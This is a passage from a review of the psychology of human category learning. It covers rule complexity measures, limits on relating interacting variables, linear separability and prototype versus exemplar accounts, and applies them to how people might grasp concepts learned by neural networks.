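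"If and only if" is the opposite of exclusive-or, so including it makes the rule for Type VI short again. The model can avoid this problem because it gives each operator its own probability. In the fitted model, "if" and "if and only if" had low probabilities, but including them still improved the predictions. The short rule for Type VI uses "if and only if" twice, so it would be improbable despite having only three literals.

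The experiment also showed that Boolean complexity leaves out many concepts. The hardest third of the 108 concepts involved comparisons between objects, such as "the same shape as one of the largest" or "exactly one other element is blue", and none was a simple combination of an object's own features. Yet people learned some comparisons quickly, including "one of the smallest". A formula about the features of single objects cannot express these comparisons, so they have no Boolean complexity. The same is true of a unit in a text-processing network that tracks whether a bracket is still open, unless we treat "inside brackets" as a feature.

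### Measures that do not look for the shortest formula

Three other measures start from regularities among the members of a category.

Feldman proposed *algebraic complexity* in 2006. It breaks a category down into a minimal set of if–then rules that all its members obey, and counts the conditions in each rule. Every member of the Type I category is a square, which is a rule with no conditions. Type II needs two rules with one condition each: "if square, then black" and "if black, then square". Type VI needs four rules with two conditions each, such as "if large and black, then square". As Vigo sets out the formula, the complexity of a category with D features is

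w₀λ₀ + w₁λ₁ + … + w₍D−1₎λ₍D−1₎

where λₖ is the number of rules with k conditions. The weights wₖ rise in equal steps and add up to zero. With three features they are −½, 0 and ½, so Type I scores −½, Type II scores 0 and Type VI scores 2.

Vigo's own measure is based on *invariance*, the extent to which a category stays the same when one of its features changes. Take all the members, switch one feature (turning every large object small and every small object large, for example), and find the share qᵢ of the resulting objects that belong to the category. Repeat this for each feature. For a category with P members,

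complexity = P / (1 + √(q₁² + q₂² + … + q_D²))

In Type II, switching size leaves every member in the category, while switching shape or colour moves every member out. The shares of members that stay are therefore 1, 0 and 0, and the complexity is 4 / (1 + 1) = 2. In Types III and IV all three shares are ½, which gives a complexity of 2.14. Because the formula includes the number of members, it usually rates the smaller of two complementary sets as easier, consistent with the parity effect.

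Goodwin and Johnson-Laird prefer to count *mental models*, the separate possibilities a person must keep in mind. A learner starts with one model for each member of the category and merges models by dropping irrelevant features. In Type II, the large and small black squares become "black square" and the white triangles become "white triangle", so two models remain. In Type VI, no models can be merged, so all four remain. This is the only one of the three measures that comes with an account of what learners do, since Goodwin and Johnson-Laird doubt that people could carry out the calculations behind the other two.

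| Measure | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' errors in 1994 (%) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 14.3 |
| Literals, as Feldman published them | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Literals, corrected | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Literals with exclusive-or allowed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Errors predicted by the Bayesian rule model (%) | 0 | 17 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 48 |
| Algebraic complexity | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
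| Invariance-based complexity | 1.66 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.34 | 4.00 |
| Mental models | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Algebraic complexity and mental models both rank Type II and Type III as equally difficult, as the corrected literal counts do. Vigo's measure separates them and follows the students' errors closely. It also explains 64% of the variation across Feldman's 41 structures when the smaller set is the species. But on the full data, which include the reversed labels, it explains only 42%, compared with about 50% for algebraic complexity and 57% for mental models. These comparisons all use a single data set, and mental models, which did best on the full data, is the measure that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird themselves favour. Even so, mental models and algebraic complexity each explain some variation that the other misses.

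For a network's concept, the choice between these measures probably matters less than the fact that all of them take the features as given and nearly all of the tests used features with two values. Real features often vary continuously. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) tested regular and irregular categories in a two-dimensional space and found that description length predicted people's performance there too, which suggests that the link between simplicity and learning isn't confined to binary features.

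### The rules people write down

None of these measures directly predicts how people will describe a category. In an experiment that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review, people worked out which positions of three switches turned on a light, then described the rule. Only 2% of their descriptions were minimal Boolean formulas. Most were lists of alternatives joined by "or", as the theory of mental models predicts, but many used words that Boolean formulas lack, such as "the same position" or "the sum of the switches".

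Words like "all" can make a difficult category easy. One light came on when the switches were "all on or all off". Writing this rule with "and", "or" and "not" takes six literals, because each switch must appear twice. Every theory in the review predicts that the rule should be hard, but people found it easy. A long Boolean formula is therefore weak evidence that a network's concept will be hard to describe, since everyday language may have a short phrase for the same pattern.

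A short phrase can also leave out part of the concept. At three points in the experiment, Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants what "wudsy" meant. For some people it meant an object taller than all the rest, and for others it could also be an object tied for tallest. Participants in both groups wrote "tallest", which leaves unclear whether a tied object counts.

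## How many interacting features people can handle at once

Rule length and its rivals describe the category, but psychologists have also measured how many properties a learner can relate to one another at once. Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using problems about *interactions*, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

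### From two-way to five-way interactions

The following example, with invented ratings, shows how interactions build up. It resembles the cake examples that Du and Sun (2022) gave to students in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*. Suppose fresh chocolate cakes score 7 out of 10 and frozen ones 5, so freshness adds 2 points. Fresh carrot cakes score 8 and frozen ones 3, so freshness adds 5 points. Freshness and flavour have a *two-way interaction* because freshness adds 3 more points to carrot cakes than to chocolate cakes.

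Suppose all those cakes were iced, and that among cakes without icing, freshness is worth 2 points for chocolate and 3 for carrot. The value of freshness then differs between the flavours by 3 points with icing and 1 point without. The two-way interaction depends on icing, so there is a *three-way interaction* of 2 points. If the three-way interaction is 2 points for rich cakes but 0 for low-fat ones, there is a *four-way interaction*. If the size of the four-way interaction differs between large and small cakes, there is a *five-way interaction*.

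Each new variable doubles the number of bars in a graph of the ratings, from 4 to 8, 16 and 32. With the two values of each variable coded as +1 and −1, the size of an n-way interaction is

Σ x₁x₂ … xₙ · y,

where y is the height of a bar and the sum runs over all the bars. For the iced cakes this gives 8 − 3 − 7 + 5 = 3. Every bar enters the sum, so a person can't find the interaction by looking at only some of them.

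The same calculation works for categories if members count as 1 and non-members as 0. Type II is then a two-way interaction between shape and colour, and Type VI is a three-way interaction.

### Where performance fell to chance

The participants were 30 academics used to interpreting this kind of data, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the experiment. Each problem showed bar graphs and an incomplete description of the interaction in them, which the participant had to complete. The interactions involved two to five invented variables. The experimenters timed each answer and asked participants how confident they were.

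Halford and his co-authors concluded that four variables are about the most that people can relate at once. The academics they tested were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they were also less confident. On five-way interactions, they did no better than chance. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back," according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005).

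Larger graphs also contain more information, which might explain the decline. Du and Sun controlled for this in a later experiment with 86 students. They compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, and one four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions, so that both sides of each comparison had the same amount of text and the same number of bars. The graphs and text stayed on the screen until the student answered. Each student solved two problems of each kind, choosing from four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

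| Problem | Correct answers | Students with both problems right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 92% | 75 of 86 | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 84% | 65 of 86 | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 84% | 63 of 86 | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 72% | 50 of 86 | 65 seconds |

Adding a variable to the interaction reduced accuracy even though the amount of information was the same. Students took longer when the information doubled from one three-way interaction to two, with no added variable, but their accuracy did not change. This second comparison is less reliable because the students had more practice by then. Most students could still solve four-way problems, which fits Halford's view that four is the limit of what people can handle. The evidence that performance collapses at five variables comes only from Halford's 30 academics,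 because Du and Sun stopped at four.

Halford warned that overloaded people may simplify a task by ignoring some of its variables. Someone studying a network's concept could likewise arrive at a plausible description that leaves out an interaction. Halford's experiment measured how many variables people can relate in one step. It does not show that people would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world, as he claimed, because people can understand many things by working through them in several steps.

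### Items, relations and chunks

In *The Magical Mystery Four*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates a similar limit for memory: the central memory store of young adults holds three to five meaningful items. The limit on interactions is different, because the graphs in Du and Sun's experiment stayed in view and the students had no list to remember. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) had already argued, in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, for measuring mental capacity by the relations a person can handle instead of the number of items.

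The two limits may have a common source. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word from each list. People made more errors with longer lists, but they mostly chose another word from the same list and very rarely chose one that had not been on it. They still remembered the words but lost the link between each word and its place. Perhaps people can store only a few items reliably because they can maintain only a few links.

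What counts as one item depends on what a person already knows. If people study pairs of words until each pair is familiar, they can later recall about as many pairs as they would single words, and so about twice as many words. Psychologists call such a familiar combination a *chunk*. A baker treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as one step, while a beginner has to think about three ingredients. Halford's team invented their variables so that the academics would have no ready-made chunks.

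The study *Planning Following Stroke* describes a drawback of chunking. Speed relates distance to time, but a driver who reads it from a dial has only one quantity to think about. While treating speed as one quantity, the driver can't work out how it would change if the same journey took longer. The study also describes a second way to work within the limit, *segmentation*, in which a person splits a task into smaller parts and does them one after another.

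If a machine-learned concept depends on five properties jointly, people might learn it after practising some combination of two or three of them until they see that combination as a single property. Segmentation can also make a concept easy to apply once somebody has stated it. For example, the odd-even rule of Type VI would stay easy to follow with many more features, because people could count them one by one. The limit of four variables should therefore affect people trying to discover an interaction, or to grasp it all at once, more than people following a written procedure.

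### Working memory and the six types

None of the six SHJ types involves more than three dimensions, so all of them are within Halford's limit. People still differ in how fast they learn them. In 2011 Stephan Lewandowsky measured people's *working memory capacity*, their ability to hold and manipulate information for short periods, and compared it with their performance on all six types. People with higher capacity tended to make fewer errors on every type, according to Lloyd, Sanborn and colleagues (2017), in *Why Does Higher Working Memory Capacity Help You Learn?*

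Capacity mattered for the easier types as well as the harder ones. In *Working Memory Does Not Dissociate Between Different Perceptual Categorization Tasks*, Lewandowsky, Yang and colleagues write that a single underlying factor was enough to account for the differences between people on all six types in the 2011 results. This factor was highly correlated with working memory capacity, which Lewandowsky had measured with four verbal and spatial tasks. If capacity helped only by letting people relate more dimensions at once, it should have made little difference to Type I, which needs only one.

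Lloyd and colleagues suggest that capacity is the number of hypotheses a learner can consider at once. In their model, each hypothesis is a small decision tree, such as "if square, then A; if triangle, then B". After every trial, the model gives more weight to trees that predicted the right answer, replaces improbable trees with copies of more probable ones, and tries random changes to them. With more trees, the model is more likely to have a good one among them. On average, it learned faster as the number of trees rose from 1 to about 20, after which adding more made little difference. The model learned Type I fastest and Type VI slowest, but it did not learn Type II faster than Types III to V. The advantage for Type II was extremely small in Lewandowsky's data.

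The 2011 experiment can't show how people used their working memory, because they may have memorised the eight answers or relied on partial rules. Lewandowsky and colleagues later used striped patches that are hard to memorise, and greater working memory capacity again helped about equally whether or not the category had a simple verbal rule.

### Rule-seekers and memorisers

Working memory seems to affect how fast people learn more than what they learn. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, tested whether some people habitually look for rules while others memorise examples. They gave 96 people, recruited online, five tasks that distinguish the two strategies. The same people also took three working memory tests, which required them to remember letters or positions while checking sums, sentences or patterns.

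In one of the strategy tasks, people learned which invented words named plants and which named animals. All the plant names ended in "t" and all the animal names in "k", but there were only 12 words, so people could also memorize each one. The test included altered words, such as "lonsint" in place of the animal name "lonsink". The rule makes "lonsint" a plant, while its resemblance to "lonsink" suggests an animal. Of the 80 people who had learned the training words well enough to be included in the analysis, only 20 met the standard for following the rule.

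Another task was about an imaginary organism on Mars that absorbs one substance and releases another. The amount released followed a V-shaped curve, and people trained on the part near its lowest point. Of the 71 people, 28 found a pattern and extended it to amounts outside the training range. The others kept giving answers within the range they had seen. The remaining tasks used pairs of shapes, combinations of foods that caused allergic reactions, and pictures that people could match by appearance or by the role of each object.

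People who followed the rule in one task were somewhat more likely to do so in others. A statistical analysis separated the eight scores into two groups, one for strategy and one for working memory, with a correlation of only 0.03 between them. But consistency across tasks was not very strong. Correlations between individual strategy tasks ranged from about −0.06 to 0.40, and the food task fitted the pattern poorly.

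A person can also look like a memoriser because they looked for a rule and didn't find one. Of the 44 people Herzog and Goldwater asked about the task with shapes, 22 had looked for a rule and found one, while 17 had looked and failed. Some earlier studies found that rule learners had higher working memory, and Herzog and Goldwater are not confident that working memory and rule learning are completely unrelated.

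Their results are still compatible with Lewandowsky's, because he measured errors during learning and they measured how people treated new items. Craig and Lewandowsky found both patterns in *Whichever way you choose to categorize, working memory helps you learn* (2012). Working memory capacity predicted how quickly people learned categories but not which strategy they chose.

To find out whether someone has understood a machine-learned concept or only memorised examples of it, an experimenter should test them on new inputs that resemble members but fall outside the concept, and on unfamiliar-looking inputs that belong to it.

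### More features without more interactions

People can learn categories with more than four features, even if they can relate only about four variables at once. In 2006 Hoffman and Murphy found that people learned categories with eight features about as fast as categories with four. In both, any three features were enough for perfect accuracy. In one of the three experiments, the eight-feature group reached perfect accuracy sooner, and they learned more of the features than the four-feature group.

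*Do Additional Features Help or Hurt Category Learning?*, by Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues, showed that the effect of extra features depends on whether they help predict the category. In the study, 886 people sorted drawings of amoebas with 4, 10 or 16 legs, each leg in one of two forms. Sixteen legs allow 65,536 different amoebas, of which each person saw at most 100. When every leg predicted the category 90% of the time, people did equally well with any number of legs. When only one leg was predictive, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower with 16 legs than with 4.

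Vong and colleagues explain both results by supposing that people can use only a few features at a time. If every feature is informative, any few of them are enough, but if only one is, the learner has to find it, and each irrelevant feature makes the search longer. Adding useful features that each contribute separately therefore seems to add little difficulty.

### Additive and joint dependence in a network

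A network's concept can depend on many inputs *additively*, where each input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount regardless of the others, or *jointly*, where the effect of one input changes with the others. The experiments suggest that this difference will affect how easily people learn the concept more than the number of inputs will.

A concept with nine binary features has 512 possible feature combinations, assumed here to be equally common. If an object belongs when it has at least five of the features, each feature adds one point to a score with a cut-off of five. A person who looks at only three features and goes with the majority will sort about 71% of the objects correctly, which gives them a useful approximation to improve on. If an object belongs when it has an odd number of features, a person who tracks eight of the nine will still be right only half the time, so they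 get no sign that they are close.

Researchers can test whether inputs interact by switching one input on and off while varying the others. If the network's score always changes by the same amount, the dependence is additive. If the change varies, the formula used for the cakes gives the size of each interaction, with the score in place of the rating.

People should learn to sort new cases of additive concepts fairly well, even with many inputs, but they will often describe the concept using only a few of them. For joint concepts, people should find three interacting inputs manageable and four difficult. They should fail to grasp five at once unless they already treat some of them as a single chunk. Nobody has tested these predictions on concepts taken from a network.

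## Linear separability and human category learning

A category is *linearly separable* if a person can sort objects into or out of it by giving points for each feature and comparing the total with a cut-off. One major theory of category learning implies that people should learn such categories more easily than others. Psychologists have tested this prediction repeatedly, with conflicting results.

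To state the definition exactly, let each feature x₁, …, xₙ of an object be 1 if the object has it and 0 if not. A category is linearly separable if there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a cut-off t such that

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t

for every member and for no non-member. In a plot of two dimensions, a straight line then divides members from non-members. The term has nothing to do with separable dimensions, the ones people can attend to one at a time. To keep the two apart, linearly separable categories are called "linear" below, and the rest "nonlinear".

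Finding one set of weights that works shows that a category is linear. One way to show that a category is nonlinear is to find two members and two non-members with the same feature totals. In Type II, for example, the large black square and the large white triangle are members, while the large white square and the large black triangle are not. Each pair contains one square, one triangle, one black object, one white object and two large objects, so the two pairs have the same combined score whatever the weights. But the two members must together score more than 2t and the two non-members must not, so no set of weights can work.

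| Type | Linear? | Weights that work, or pairs with equal totals |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | One point for a square; members score more than ½ |
| II | No | Large black square + large white triangle (members); large white square + large black triangle (non-members) |
| III | No | Large white square + small black triangle (members); small white square + large black triangle (non-members) |
| IV | Yes | One point each for large, black and square; members score more than 1½ |
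| V | No | Large black square + small white triangle (members); small white square + large black triangle (non-members) |
| VI | No | Large black square + small white square (members); small black square + large white square (non-members) |

The test can miss nonlinear categories, because with more features the conflict may appear only in larger groups of members and non-members. Types I and IV account for 14 of the 70 ways to divide the eight objects equally. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) studies the same restriction for devices that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

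People usually learn Type II faster than Type IV, even though only Type IV is linearly separable, so linear separability can't be the main thing that makes a category easy to learn. However, the two types also differ in that learners can ignore one dimension in Type II but need all three in Type IV. Types III and V also require all three dimensions, but they are not linearly separable. Rosedahl and Ashby (2022), in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, point out that in the 1994 results the error rate for Type IV falls between those for Types III and V.

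### Why prototypes favour linear categories

Suppose a learner remembers a prototype for each of two categories and assigns a new object to the category whose prototype it matches on more features. Each feature then counts toward one category or the other by a fixed amount, regardless of the object's other features. Features that matter more can get larger weights. Either way, the learner compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, so it can only draw linear boundaries.

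This works perfectly for Type IV, where the typical member is the large black square, the typical non-member is the small white triangle, and every object is closer to the typical example of its own group. In Type V, the small white triangle is a member even though it differs from the typical member in every feature, so a learner who relies on prototypes alone will keep misclassifying it. Prototype theories therefore predict that people will learn nonlinear categories slowly or not at all.

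Exemplar theories make no such prediction. They multiply the effects of mismatches, so one very similar remembered case counts for more than several moderately similar ones. On this account, a category is easy to learn when it has many pairs of similar items inside it and few across its boundary.

### The matched categories of 1981

Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, tested the two predictions against each other in four experiments. In the last one, 32 people sorted photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and smile. Half of them learned a linear pair of categories and half a nonlinear pair. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz, in *Linear separability and human category learning*, list both:

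| Linear: A | Linear: B | Nonlinear: A | Nonlinear: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 001 | 100 | 000 |
| 101 | 010 | 011 | 001 |
| 011 | 100 | 111 | 110 |

If the digits stand for dark hair, long hair and an open smile, then 110 is a face with long dark hair and a closed smile. In the linear pair, faces in A have two of the three features and faces in B have one. This is Type IV without its two central objects, 111 and 000. The nonlinear pair fails the quick test because 100 and 011 in A have the same totals as 001 and 110 in B.

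The two structures are otherwise closely matched. In both, a rule based on any single feature classifies four of the six faces correctly. On average, two faces agree on one feature if they are from the same category and on 1⅓ if they are from different categories. The structures differ in their close pairs, which are pairs of faces that agree on all but one feature. The linear structure has six close pairs, all across the category boundary. The nonlinear structure also has six, but two of them are within a category.

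Exemplar theory predicts that the nonlinear structure will be easier to learn. In the similarity calculation used for the six types, with s = ¼, an object's own category supplies 69% of its total similarity in the linear structure and 74% in the nonlinear one.

Neither prediction came true. In up to 108 trials, people made an average of 39.5 errors with the linear structure and 38 with the nonlinear one, a difference that could easily be chance. Medin and Schwanenflugel concluded that there was no evidence that linear separability is a major constraint on human classification, and many later researchers tested their models against the result.

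The experiment was weaker evidence than its influence suggests. Only 11 of the 32 people completed two error-free blocks within the 18 allowed. Average accuracy was about 65%, roughly what a person would get by using hair colour alone, and that rule works equally well for both structures. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

### A larger replication

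Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, taught the same structures to 270 students over 25 blocks of training, using squares and triangles in place of faces. This time accuracy was clearly higher for the nonlinear structure. It averaged 80.6% during training, against 74.5% for the linear structure, and 92.3% against 83.8% in a final test without feedback. The 1981 experiment had only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference for an effect of this size.

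Two objects in the nonlinear structure, 100 and 110, resemble the other category's typical member more than their own category's. Students learned these exceptions more slowly than the other objects, but by the final test only 18 of the 126 students made any mistakes on them. Only three put both in the wrong category, as someone relying on prototypes would.

Exemplar theory predicts the difference from the close pairs alone, so the result doesn't mean that people prefer nonlinear categories as such. Rosedahl and Ashby add that the nonlinear category has a shorter Boolean rule, with five literals against eight. Those counts apply only if the rule must exclude the two objects that students never saw in training. If the rule may include or exclude them, the nonlinear category still has the shorter rule, but only by four literals to five.

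In the final test, the students who learned the linear structure also sorted the two central objects, 111 and 000, which had not appeared in training. Anyone who had been counting features would have sorted both correctly, since 111 has even more of Category A's features than the trained members do. Yet students chose the matching category only 53.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Even the 67 students who made no mistakes on the trained objects did no better on the new ones. People can apparently learn a linear category without learning anything like the weighted sum that defines it, at least when there are only six objects to remember.

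### Larger categories with clearer differences

Critics of the 1981 study objected that its categories have little coherence, because faces in the same category have less in common with each other, on average, than with faces in the other category. Smith, Murray and Minda (1997), in *Straight talk about linear separability*, used larger and better differentiated categories to repeat earlier comparisons, and concluded that prototypes and linear separability may matter more for such categories. Rosedahl and Ashby read the results as showing no overall difference in difficulty, but note that people did poorly on the exceptions that made the categories nonlinear.

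Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, used similar categories, each with seven six-letter nonsense words. One category might centre on the prototype "gafuzi" and the other on "wysero", with the remaining words mixing letters from the two. In the linear version, every word had at least four letters from its own prototype. In the nonlinear version, six words in each category had at least five letters from their own prototype, but the seventh had five letters from the other category's prototype. Smith and Minda matched the two versions on average similarity, so in both, two different words from the same category agreed in about 3.5 of the six positions, and words from different categories in about 2.1.

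After 392 trials, the 16 students who learned the linear version were right 84% of the time, and the 16 who learned the nonlinear version were right 81% of the time. In a second experiment with 560 trials, the figures were 89% and 86%. These small differences favour the linear version, but Smith and Minda report a significant effect only for practice.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because ignoring exceptions lowers it less when categories are larger. Sorting by prototypes gets 12 of the 14 words right (86%) in the nonlinear version, but only four of the six objects (67%) in the 1981 structure. A student who never learned the two exceptional words could therefore match the average score in the second experiment. Someone who ignored the exceptions among six objects would do badly and have a reason to try another strategy.

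In a 2001 experiment, participants learned four categories at once, with three or nine patterns in each, and found linearly separable categories easier to learn. More participants seemed limited to linear boundaries when the categories were large. Rosedahl and Ashby caution that the meaning of linear separability is less clear with four categories.

The number of objects and their similarity together explain much of the conflict. When there are only a few, easily confused objects, prototypes are little help, and people can memorise the answers. When many objects cluster around two clear centres, prototypes work well from the start, and exceptions take longer to learn. The length of training also matters, because short training may end before people have learned the exceptions, while long training gives them time to memorise individual cases. No experiment described here varied all these factors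 separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

### Continuous dimensions and helpful hints

Rosedahl and Ashby also noticed that in studies with binary features, nonlinear categories were usually as easy to learn as linear ones, or easier. The studies in which they were harder used continuous dimensions but had not matched the categories on other sources of difficulty.

For a fairer comparison, 120 students sorted striped disks that varied in stripe width and angle. For one group, a straight line separated the two categories, and for another, a curve did. A third group learned a stretched version of the first group's categories, in which the disks varied more along the line without getting any closer to it. In all three cases, the best strategy combines width and angle in a way that is hard to put into words.

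In the last 100 of 600 trials, the groups with the short straight boundary and the curved boundary performed almost equally well. The stretched categories were harder, with 68% correct compared with 77% for the short version, although the same line solved both. The pattern was similar when Rosedahl and Ashby left out students who seemed to be guessing or using a simple verbal rule: 85% correct for the short straight boundary, 82% for the curve and 77% for the stretched categories.

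Rosedahl and Ashby lengthened the curved categories until a formula that predicts difficulty from similarity within and between categories rated them about as hard as the straight ones. The comparison is fair only if the formula is right. The formula had already accounted for most of the differences in accuracy across earlier experiments, and it correctly predicted that stretching the categories would make them harder.

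Prior knowledge can reverse which of two category structures is easier to learn. *Causal Models and the Acquisition of Category Structure* (Waldmann, Holyoak and Fratianne, 1995) describes a 1986 study in which people learned to tell house painters from construction workers. Some learned a Type II structure and others a Type IV structure. Without a hint, people found Type IV easier because they could add up the features typical of each job. Type II became easier when the experimenters mentioned that painters may work on interiors or exteriors. Interior painters work indoors all year, while exterior painters work outdoors and stop in winter, so the hint explained why place and season went together.

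A different hint in the same study made a linear category easier to learn. Features such as "easy to grasp" and "made of metal" seem unrelated, but adding them up makes sense once someone suggests that the objects might serve as hammers. In their own five experiments, Waldmann and colleagues found that how hard a category was to learn depended on how well its structure fitted people's assumptions about cause and effect, even when people knew nothing about the topic.

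### Are everyday categories linear?

If people had trouble with nonlinear categories, one might expect to find few of them in everyday language. Researchers in Belgium and Britain examined this in 2004 with 13 pairs of related categories, such as insects and fish, or kitchen utensils and tableware. Volunteers listed examples and typical features of each category, and others marked which features applied to which examples. The researchers used these answers to build maps with two to five dimensions, placing similar things close together, and looked for a flat boundary between the categories in each pair.

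A straight line on the two-dimensional map perfectly separated the categories in seven of the eight pairs of plants and animals, all except fruits and vegetables. None of the five pairs of man-made things was perfectly separable on any of the maps, although most came close. Knives, for example, counted as tableware but fell among the kitchen utensils. When people instead chose directly which category each thing belonged to, only vehicles and construction machines, of those five pairs, became separable, and this took four dimensions.

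Everyday categories are thus often linear or nearly so, but this need not reflect a limit on what people can learn. Fish may just have more in common with each other than with insects. The maps may also have made separation easier, because the researchers built them from features that people had listed for those same categories.

### Linear concepts in a network

Researchers often look for a concept in a network by training a linear classifier on the network's activations. The classifier learns weights and a cut-off that separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it. If it succeeds, the concept is linearly separable in the activations, but it may still not be linearly separable in the properties a person sees.

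Type II shows how this can happen. Let a be 1 for triangles and 0 for squares, and let b be 1 for white objects and 0 for black ones. No weighted sum of a and b separates black squares and white triangles from the rest. But suppose the network also has a unit for the product ab, which is 1 only for white triangles. The sum

2ab − a − b

is 0 for every member and −1 for every non-member, so any cut-off between the two values works. Like the property "match", which turned Type II into Type I, the new feature makes the category simpler for the network but not for a person looking at the shapes.

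Psychologists have used the same device to model human learning. Waldmann and colleagues explain that the simplest networks, which connect inputs directly to outputs, cannot learn nonlinear categories. In 1988 Gluck and Bower gave such a network extra inputs for combinations of features, and it eventually did better on Type II than on Type IV, as people usually do. But the number of inputs grows quickly as features are added. Three binary features need seven inputs to cover all the single features and their products, while 20 features need more than a million.

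Those seven inputs are enough to make all 70 equal divisions of the eight objects linear, even Type VI. More generally, a linear classifier trained on a layer with thousands of units can often separate a few hundred inputs into almost any two groups, even arbitrary ones. Researchers therefore need to test the classifier on new inputs before they can infer much about the network from its success.

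The experiments suggest that applying the quick test to the properties people perceive would only weakly predict how hard they will find a concept, because people learned nonlinear categories about as easily as well-matched linear ones, or more easily. A better predictor should be how similar the category's members are to each other and to near misses outside it.

If a network's concept covers many inputs and has clear typical cases and a few exceptions, people will probably learn the typical cases first and keep misclassifying the exceptions. Their overall accuracy could still be high, so an experimenter should score the exceptions separately. Nobody has tested this prediction on concepts taken from a network.

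## Prototypes, remembered examples and rules with exceptions

How people handle the exceptions in a category depends on what they remember from training. Someone who remembers only a prototype will keep getting the exceptions wrong, while someone who remembers individual examples, or a rule and a short list of exceptions, can get them right. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people store prototypes, examples, or rules with exceptions, and much of the argument concerns one set of nine objects.

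### The 5-4 structure

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, devised a pair of categories with five objects in Category A and four in Category B. Psychologists call this nine-object design the *5-4 structure*, and at least 30 studies have used it. The objects were cards showing geometric shapes. In the codes below, the four digits stand for colour, form, size and number, in that order. For one participant, the 1s might mean red, triangle, large and two shapes, and the 0s green, circle, small and one shape, so 1110 would be a single large red triangle.

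| Category | Object | Features shared with own prototype | Share of similarity from own category | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1110 | 3 of 4 | 73% | 4.9 |
| A | 1010 | 2 of 4 | 88% | 3.3 |
| A | 1011 | 3 of 4 | 93% | 3.2 |
| A | 1101 | 3 of 4 | 78% | 4.8 |
| A | 0111 | 3 of 4 | 78% | 4.5 |
| B | 1100 | 2 of 4 | 66% | 5.5 |
| B | 0110 | 2 of 4 | 66% | 5.2 |
| B | 0001 | 3 of 4 | 86% | 3.9 |
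| B | 0000 | 4 of 4 | 92% | 3.1 |

No single feature defines either category, although the two are linearly separable. On each dimension, most objects in A have a 1, so the prototype of A is 1111, which did not appear in training. The prototype of B is 0000, although form is a weak clue because half the objects in B have a 1 on that dimension.

The objects 1110 and 1010 show where the theories disagree. On the prototype account, a learner relies on a weighted sum of the features that an object shares with the prototype:

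similarity to prototype = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + w₄m₄

Here mₖ is 1 if the object matches the prototype on dimension k and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights add up to 1. The object 1110 scores w₁ + w₂ + w₃ and 1010 scores w₁ + w₃. 1110 never scores lower than 1010, however the learner divides attention, so people should find it at least as easy. With equal weights, 1010 is halfway between the two prototypes.

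On the exemplar account, a learner compares the object with every remembered case, and

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B),

where S_A and S_B are its total similarities to the cases in A and in B. Each mismatch multiplies similarity by s, as in the calculation for the six SHJ types. For 1110 this gives

(1 + s + 3s²) / (1 + 3s + 3s² + s³ + s⁴),

and for 1010

(1 + 2s + 2s³) / (1 + 2s + 3s² + 3s³).

If s is ¼, the results are 73% for 1110 and 88% for 1010, so 1010 should be easier. Two other objects in A differ from 1010 in only one feature, and no object in B does. For 1110, there is one such object in A and two in B. The prediction reverses only if s is above about 0.83, when all the objects look much alike to the learner.

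Medin and Schaffer gave the cards to 32 people, who went through the set as many as 16 times. They averaged 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010, a significant difference in the direction exemplar theory predicts. The simple calculation with s = ¼ also puts all nine objects in nearly the same order as the errors do.

The advantage is less clear in other results. Only 19 people completed an error-free run through the cards, and when everyone sorted old and new cards in a later test, the two models predicted the order of the results about equally well. Medin and Schaffer repeated the experiment with drawings of faces, which were harder to tell apart. The difference in errors between 1110 and 1010 was reliable only among the 14 of 32 people who had mastered the task. All 14 also responded faster to 1010.

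Exemplar theory can explain two findings that had seemed to require a stored prototype. People classify prototypes well even when they have never seen them, and in the experiment with cards they put the prototype 1111 in Category A 94% of the time. But 1111 differs in only one feature from four of the five objects in A, so people could classify it from their memories of those objects alone.

Over time, people's accuracy also tends to fall faster on the objects they trained on than on new ones, including the prototype, as if they had a separate and more durable memory of the category. Medin and Schaffer suggest that forgetting makes remembered objects easier to confuse, which raises s. In their example with six training objects, raising s from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers accuracy from 91% to 63% on one old object, but only from 91% to 69% on a new one.

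### Prototypes early, examples late

Smith and Minda suspected that small, confusable categories and long training had made exemplar memory look more general than it is. They therefore fitted both models to each student's answers in successive stretches of 56 trials, using the nonsense-word categories with seven words each. In their prototype model, the probability of a correct answer is

G/2 + (1 − G)(w₁m₁ + … + w₆m₆),

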